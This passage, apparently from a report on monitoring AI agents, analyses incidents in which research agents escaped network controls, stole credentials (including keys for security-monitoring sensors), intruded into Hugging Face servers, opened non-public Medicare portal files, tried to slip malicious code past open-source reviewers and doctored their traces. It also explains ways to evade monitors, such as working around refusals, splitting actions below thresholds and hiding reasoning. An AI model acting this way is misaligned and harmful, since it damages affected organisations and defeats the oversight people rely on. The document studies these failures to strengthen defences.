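The recovered actions span just under 108 hours, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The average rate was:

17,600 / 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour

At that average rate, agents take about 82 actions in 30 minutes. On the peak day, 11 July, they took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour and 160 every 30 minutes.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In that hour, agents would take about 163 actions at the average rate and 320 at the rate of 11 July. An hour is much better than a delay of several days, but it is counted only from when a monitor detects the problem.

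The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned secret data, including production credentials. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, an agent had shared credentials with the others. An alert 30 minutes after the server returned the data would have come four minutes too late to prevent this. It would still have given Hugging Face almost 11 hours to replace the credentials and take the affected service offline before agents first ran their own commands on a production server, at 16:07.

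On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. Under the new rule, if notification, assessment and shutdown each took 30 minutes, they would have paused the runs by about 13:30 at the latest. That is more than an hour before the most damaging theft of OpenAI's credentials that day, at 14:43.

### Inventory

OpenAI knew which test was running, and responders traced the 27 June and 19 July alarms to ExploitGym, but it knew less about what the agents had created. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up on an internal service. Agents had created two earlier administrator accounts on 26 June, nine days before responders discovered that compromise. Comparing the service's account list with a register of approved administrators each day could have exposed those accounts within a day.

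OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. But OpenAI says training and use of the main model ended on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. That version had little traffic, so a search for heavy use could easily have missed it. A register linking each saved version to its running jobs would have given responders a list to check.

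### Credentials

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for an internal service, which gave each agent a starting point for seeking more access. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but agents then found other ways in.

Outside OpenAI, agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, all with write access to the platform. From there the agents reached a production server. Secrets on that server led them to more credentials for cloud services, code repositories, and the company's private network and messaging system. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they advanced mostly by using exposed service credentials. It recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials.

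An expiry date limits how long a leaked credential can be used. The material in the public repositories included a cloud credential issued at 18:01 on 11 July, which agents left there two or three hours later. It expired at 00:13, so anyone who found it had about four hours at most to use it. A database credential in the same collection had no expiry date and would work until someone replaced it.

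Narrow permissions stopped some attempts. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential for a Hugging Face server, but it allowed the agent to read information only about that server and its workload. Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got around this limit by finding more powerful credentials elsewhere.

The theft at 14:43 on 19 July was especially important for monitoring because agents read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, two hours and 40 minutes after that tool had raised the alarm. These were among 956 secrets that the agents read in OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials.

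OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials, and what they could have done with them depends on the permissions. They might have been able to submit false records if the credentials only allowed sending data, or to switch sensors off if the credentials allowed administering them. In either case, the tool's later records would no longer be clearly independent of the agents, and an investigator would want to compare them with logs that could not be accessed with the stolen credentials. The monitoring tool's credentials should also have been kept in a separate store, so that agents that took over the research environment could not read them.

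### Separation

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and blocked direct access to the internet. On 9 July, the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, but the agent then got out through a shared internal service that had a legitimate connection to the outside. Agents on unrelated tasks could also affect each other through this service. The separate containers gave limited protection because they all depended on a service that agents could compromise.

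Hugging Face had a similar weakness. Its data-processing servers handled files from strangers and also held credentials for other systems. Agents ran code on 41 of these servers and, by OpenAI's account, went from one server to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to TechTrenches, Hugging Face judged that the individual weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could also have found them, but the agents worked faster and at a larger scale.

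Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but nobody merged it and it never reached production. Modal said its platform remained secure even though agents had taken over one customer's application.

### Alerting

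All the alarms that led either company to act came from software or network activity, and none depended on an agent admitting what it had done. This supports keeping independent records, but they are of little use if nobody connects the alarms. OpenAI's responders saw scanning in June, an administrator-level compromise in early July and unusual account activity on 19 July, but at first treated them as separate problems. The alert on 5 July came only after heavy agent activity had made the service unavailable.

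OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning and actions would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its searches using behaviour it already knew had occurred, and finding a known incident is easier than recognising a new one among millions of ordinary runs. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the system.

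### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what could run on its servers. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. That addresses the weekend delay, provided the software correctly identifies the signal as serious.

OpenAI removed the shared service from the affected research environment and required every job there to run in a small virtual machine. It is also adding decoys, sensors on individual machines and a second, independent layer of network isolation. SANS recommends decoys too, because agents cannot easily tell them from real credentials or systems.

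When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing several other measures, including tools to stop every run of a particular test or model and automatic shutdown when staff do not answer an alarm. OpenAI is also defining who must respond to different kinds of agent behaviour and who may pause the work. The episode on 27 June suggests that defining these roles may matter as much as better sensors, because the sensor worked but staff let the run continue.

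### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion began, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI learned of the act at some point in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened. A log of outgoing requests, kept outside the agent's control, could have shortened this delay. Software could have compared each destination with the sites the task required and raised an alarm when the agent contacted a government health portal.

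The portal's access log could also have helped. If it recorded the file, the time, the network address and any account used, the portal's operator could have looked for non-public files opened without a valid reason. The operator could then have investigated the access and contacted whoever controlled the network address.

Another 10 to 40 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and its notice to the government. More telemetry from June would have shortened this period only if OpenAI was still trying to find out what the agent had opened. An incident file would have been more useful if it gave the time of discovery, a deadline for notifying the government and the name of the person responsible for doing so. OpenAI could have sent a short preliminary notice and the details later.

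A late notice can also arrive after evidence has been deleted. If the portal's operator kept access logs for 60 days, for example, it would have deleted the entries for 18 June on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's notice. The government would then have had to rely largely on OpenAI's records to learn what the portal had disclosed.

### Comparing the delays

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
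| Agents first obtained non-public data | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | 20 July, after 9 days | August, after 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 10 to 40 days later |
| Total delay before notice | 9 days | 84 days |

Hugging Face had already detected its intruder when OpenAI made contact, so it could begin its defence without OpenAI's notice. OpenAI's responders could also compare their own findings with Hugging Face's public disclosure, and the two companies could confirm the connection in one exchange. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government about the access 12 weeks after it happened. An organisation in that position has to detect the access itself or wait for the agent's operator to report it.

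The intrusions also differed greatly in size. Agents left thousands of traces in the Hugging Face case and had earlier caused an outage at OpenAI, yet OpenAI took nine days to recognise its role. An intrusion in which agents opened only a few files would leave much weaker signals. An alarm for connections to unexpected destinations could have helped in both cases. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet reached an outside website, more than 76 hours before a Hugging Face server first returned secret data.

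## How systems that reason and adapt complicate monitoring

An alarm for connections to unexpected destinations works only if someone can say which destinations to expect. That is easy for a payroll program that contacts the same two servers every night, but harder for an agent that plans its own work, because the agent may reach a reasonable result in a way nobody foresaw. It may vary its method from day to day, try another when a control blocks a request, or behave differently when its surroundings resemble a test. It may also share the work with other agents, and its behavior may change overnight when the provider updates the model.

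### The same task, done differently each time

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Early differences can grow. If the invoice agent happens to search the mailbox before the purchasing database, it reads different material first, which influences its next request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an agent's context and environment also vary, so identical prompts can lead to different actions.

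An agent with three reasonable options at each of eight steps has 3^8 = 6,561 possible routes. The invoice agent handles about 800 payments a month, so its baseline could lack most of the harmless routes. A detector that flags every new route will raise constant false alarms, but one that tolerates new routes can miss misuse.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on validating agents and argues that testers need to define which variations in behavior are acceptable instead of requiring exact repetition. For the invoice agent, a company could allow lookups in any order but require every payment to match a purchase order.

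Because an agent's behavior can vary between runs, a company that reruns a suspicious task and sees the agent behave well cannot conclude that the first run was harmless. When OpenAI recreated earlier incidents to test new safeguards, it cautioned that the model might not attempt the same unwanted action again.

### Another route after a refusal

When a gateway refuses a request from an ordinary program, the program usually stops or repeats the request. An agent receives the refusal as text and uses it to plan its next step, so it can work around a control the same way it works around a broken website.

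Suppose the invoice agent requests a payment of £14,200 and the policy decision point denies it because the limit is £10,000. The agent then makes two payments of £7,100 to the same supplier, perhaps only to finish its task. Both payments are within the limit, so a monitor that checks each request separately may not link them to the denied one.

Persistence of this kind can increase from one model to the next. OpenAI says in its July 2026 report on long-running models that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the project's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the project's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, whereas earlier models gave up.

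Many attempts can defeat a control that would probably stop any single one. If each new route has a 2% chance of finding a gap, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is:

1 - 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The company could therefore hold any further payment to that supplier until someone has looked into the refusal.

### Conduct that changes when observation seems likely

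Rao and colleagues identify the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour as one barrier specific to security monitoring. They cite research warning that a model might appear cooperative while someone monitors or evaluates it, then pursue other goals when the risk of detection is low. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to tell whether a model was trying to subvert its own monitoring. The NIST report documents this concern but does not measure how often models try to do this.

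A model can behave better in tests than in deployment without having a hidden plan. If the tasks that developers score during training share recognisable features, such as unusually tidy files or invented company names, the model can learn to associate good conduct with those features. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may adapt their behaviour to get good results in an evaluation, even when no evaluation is taking place.

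It is hard to test whether models recognise an evaluation, because asking them can suggest that they are in one. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) studied how models respond to criminal instructions. It also asked four models, all now fairly old, whether they were in an evaluation or in real use, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently identified an evaluation, and GPT 5.2 did so seven times. The other two mostly refused to engage. But the transcripts showed that models treated the question as a sign of a test, so the researchers could not say whether recognising a test explained any of the good behaviour.

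*Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched the visible text from 1,680 agent runs for phrases that suggest awareness of a test. Most matches were ordinary uses of words like "supervisor". The clearer cases usually came with a refusal or a safe result, but one came with the unwanted behaviour the study was measuring. The search could not find awareness that a model never put into words or that was in encrypted reasoning.

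If a company tests its agent with fake invoices that the agent can recognise, the results may show only how it behaves during tests. The results should be more representative if the fakes copy the format of real invoices and arrive through the normal mailbox.

### Work divided among agents

When several agents share a job, each agent's activity may look ordinary. Suppose a company raises an alarm if any agent reads more than 100 customer records in an hour. Ten agents could each read 60 in that hour, for a total of 600, without triggering the alarm. This can happen without anyone planning it, for example when an agent splits a large request among ten subagents.

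Finding the cause of an error afterwards is also difficult. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve an incorrect payment. Each agent makes a limited decision, and their fragmented logs make it hard to work out which decision caused the error.

The company can count reads by the asset at risk as well as by agent. A limit on total reads from the customer table would detect the 600 records however many agents shared the work. Task identifiers also help, but only when the agents are working on the same task. In the UK tests described below, one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, though each was making a separate attempt at the challenge.

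### Updates that change normal behaviour overnight

Suppose the provider releases a new version of the model behind the invoice agent. The next morning, the agent checks each purchase order twice and uses a tool it had ignored. Both changes depart from the baseline, but neither is misuse. The deployer can cause similar changes by editing the agent's instructions or adding a tool.

Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. Researchers have paid relatively little attention to the problem. Mirto and colleagues classified only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about whether evidence for an agent's good behaviour stays valid over time, compared with 105 about evaluating behaviour. They counted papers without judging their quality.

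### A monitor moved from one model to another

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, offers a measurement of how badly a baseline can fail when the model changes. The preprint draws on 2,823 agent runs. Its main monitor reads telemetry from each step, including the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and which tool it used. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, then measures how far the actual step differs from the prediction. It adds up these surprises so that a series of small ones can also raise an alarm:

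S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + z_t - k)

S_t is the running total after step t, z_t is the surprise at that step on a standard scale, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. If k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 3, a surprise of 0.8 at every step adds 0.3 to the total each time and reaches the threshold after ten steps, but a surprise of 0.4 at every step adds nothing. Gradual change can therefore go undetected, and Dubey found that slow drift away from a goal evaded every monitor of this kind in the study.

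Dubey reports performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of healthy runs wrongly flagged at each alarm threshold. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy run, with a tie counting as half.

For example, suppose three failed runs score 9, 6 and 4, and four healthy runs score 7, 3, 2 and 1. There are 12 possible pairs. The failed run scores higher in ten of them, so:

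AUROC = 10 / 12 = 0.83

A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every failed run scores above every healthy one.

Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5, a small openly released model, then applied it to runs by another, Llama 3.1, keeping the tasks, tools and plan for planting failures the same. AUROC was 0.527, about chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It could distinguish Llama's failures only after Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, which raised AUROC to 0.885.

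A second transfer, to a smaller Qwen model, gave a less clear result. The monitor's performance again fell to chance, but recalibration raised AUROC only to 0.556, so failures in that model's runs may simply have been hard to detect.

Fitting the monitor took 1.7 seconds. Collecting healthy runs takes much longer because someone has to check that they are healthy, and just after an update the company has none from the new version. It could collect them before switching by trying the new version on copied tasks. The six agencies also recommend keeping a way to roll back, which would let the company return to the version its monitor fits.

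A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still miss most failures. On runs from other researchers, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures when the threshold allowed for 5% false alarms. In most of those failures, the run ended within three steps of the first problem, so surprises had little time to add up.

Fixed checks transferred better. They recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results and confirmed that it had made every required call. Without any adjustment, they caught all 110 failures in a set of Llama runs and raised no false alarms on the ten healthy ones. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%. The checks also could not detect a wrong but plausible number from a tool, because the agent's total would still match the tool results.

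Dubey planted most of the failures, and few resembled deliberate misuse. In a small test with 11 naturally occurring failures, the monitor ranked failed runs no better than chance. The models were also small and came from different developers, so an update within one product line might disrupt a baseline less than this transfer between models did.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered several of these difficulties at once. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cyber security challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

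| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its reviewers. A reviewer rejected the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

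The share of runs with such actions, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is not a forecast for ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

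Willison found the behaviour entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters. Those conditions are a good reason not to generalise from how often it happened. The incident is still useful evidence about monitoring, because AISI did not anticipate the behaviour and its security team had to discover it.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general network monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs and found the other cases. The general monitoring did work, but up to three days late, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran.

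AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their actions affected real people. An agent that wrongly believes it is in an exercise might take more risks, because it treats the people it contacts as fictional. This complicates the usual worry that agents behave better when they believe they are being observed.

### Why a quiet monitor is weak evidence

These difficulties lead to an argument against taking comfort from a lack of alarms:

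1. A monitor that uses a baseline assumes that future conduct will resemble past conduct, so that misuse will stand out.
2. A system that reasons and adapts can break that resemblance.
3. The monitor's silence is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

The argument is incomplete, because a system that departs from its past behavior should trigger alarms, and in Dubey's experiment the old baseline produced far too many. A lack of alarms is misleading in two situations. Staff may raise the alarm threshold after an update to stop false alarms, and so miss real ones too. Or the system may cause harm while appearing normal on every feature the monitor measures, as with the ten agents that each read 60 records.

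The strength of the evidence depends on how likely silence would be if something were wrong. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has misused its access in a given week. Its monitor stays quiet in 95% of weeks without misuse and catches misuse in 90% of weeks with it. After a quiet week, the chance of misuse is:

(0.10 x 0.10) / (0.10 x 0.10 + 0.90 x 0.95) = 1.2%

Now suppose the agent's methods have changed and the monitor catches misuse in only 20% of the weeks when it occurs:

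(0.10 x 0.80) / (0.10 x 0.80 + 0.90 x 0.95) = 8.6%

A week without alerts is good evidence of little misuse if the monitor catches most misuse, but it barely changes the company's estimate if the monitor misses most of it. The monitor may look equally reassuring in both cases, so the company needs a recent detection rate to know which case it is in. A rate measured before the last update, or with tests that the agent can recognise, may be much too high.

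### Three replies and their limits

**Permissions bind an agent whatever it intends.** For actions the agent cannot take, this reply succeeds, because the monitor has nothing to miss.

Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent harm that the remaining permissions allow. AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, and the same access let them contact strangers. Permissions also depend on software that may have flaws, and a persistent agent has more time to find them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents got past narrow permissions by finding more powerful credentials.

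**Constant observation leaves no unobserved period to exploit.** An agent that behaves well only when observed would always have a reason to behave well. Continuous monitoring at least removes the predictable gaps between occasional inspections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

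This reply is mistaken because a monitor can record an action without anyone recognising it. AISI had transcripts of the runs, but for up to three days nobody recognised what they contained. An agent that adapted to monitoring would not need to wait for a gap in observation if the monitor always ignored the relevant feature. Constant observation can also encourage good behaviour only if the agent responds to being watched, and an agent following hidden instructions may not.

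**Rules about forbidden outcomes don't need a baseline.** A rule such as "No payment without a purchase order" applies before and after an update, whatever route the agent takes. Dubey's fixed checks worked on a second model without adjustment, which supports this point.

But someone has to think of the outcome in advance. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people because it hadn't seen a need to. The outcome also has to be visible in a record, and fraud through permitted payments often isn't. Some rules detect an outcome only after the damage is done, such as when stolen data appears in public.

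Participants in NIST's workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people use it for control. If a company rewards an agent for matching every payment to a purchase order, the agent may learn to accept poor matches. Measured compliance would then be perfect while fraud increased. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, in which people search where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be.

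The three measures work better together than separately, because permissions reduce the number of harmful actions that the rules and the monitor must cover. Combining different kinds of monitor also helps. In Dubey's tests, an AI model acting as a judge caught every case of planted goal drift but only 18% of cases in which the agent received corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all the cases of corrupted information on the same runs. If neither monitor raises an alert, that is therefore better evidence that nothing went wrong than the lack of an alert from one alone, at least for the kinds of failure that one of them can detect.

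### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

If a system is refused a payment of £14,200 and then makes two payments of £7,100, a monitor that reads the whole sequence can connect them. OpenAI adopted this approach after its long-running model was blocked and then took steps that each looked acceptable but together achieved what the control was meant to prevent. The company's new monitor checks the sequence as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

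Long runs need such review partly because models can get worse at remembering instructions as a run continues. OpenAI found this problem in its models and trained the new model to retain instructions. A restriction that the agent followed at step 10 may still need checking at step 400.

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It does not give the number of cases or a detection rate. In one miss, the model explored other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. A deployer with confidential data on those machines might consider that miss more severe.

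OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Its monitoring could have missed some cases, so the value of this result depends on the detection rate, which OpenAI did not publish.

Alerting the user makes sense when the agent has exceeded its instructions. It doesn't help if the user is misusing the agent, so a company would want serious alerts to go to its security team as well.

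Reading whole sequences is expensive. If a reviewer rereads the full history after each of 500 steps, it has to process:

1 + 2 + ... + 500 = 125,250 steps

A review after every 50 steps would require only 2,750, but an agent could take up to 49 further steps before the next review. The company could review immediately after a refusal or before a high-risk action, and otherwise every 50 steps. Summaries can also reduce how much the reviewer has to read, but software outside the agent should produce them, because an agent's summary of its own history is a self-report.

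The method also depends on collecting the whole sequence. If the work is spread over several agents or continues in a new session the next day, each part may again look harmless.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and it can suggest a purpose, which action logs rarely do. For example, when OpenAI's long-running model worked around the control, it openly stated what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor that had read the text could have raised an alarm without inferring the aim from separate steps.

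Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", and that OpenAI credits the monitoring with helping to reduce unwanted behaviour. Rao and colleagues cite work that describes promising early results but notes that researchers still need to find the best way to build these monitors.

A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only as far as it reflects what drives the model's actions. A model can do some of its computation without writing it down, and what it writes may leave out the consideration that mattered most. If developers reward harmless-looking reasoning during training, a model may also learn to produce it without changing its conduct, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

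A model's design can also make it harder to monitor. A looped transformer passes its internal results through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it produces a word. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of this design in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

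In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore behave better on average while its written reasoning becomes less useful for catching the misbehavior that remains. OpenAI says it is still investigating, and that the results show a need for methods that do not rely on reading the reasoning.

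To keep reasoning readable, developers might have to release slightly less capable models or spend more on computing, a tradeoff that research cited by Rao and colleagues calls a "monitorability tax". A developer whose competitors do not accept this tradeoff has an incentive to abandon it too, which is an argument for a common standard.

Deployers may not receive a model's full reasoning. For some of the runs in *Instrumental Choices*, the researchers could read only summaries, while the underlying reasoning remained encrypted. A company in that position can ask what the provider's monitors read and how often they catch planted misuse, and ask again after each update.

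When the system's reasoning text is available, a stated plan to exceed a limit justifies an immediate alarm, even though the system might not carry it out. Like any other self-report, reassuring reasoning should not cancel an alarm from the gateway or the bank.
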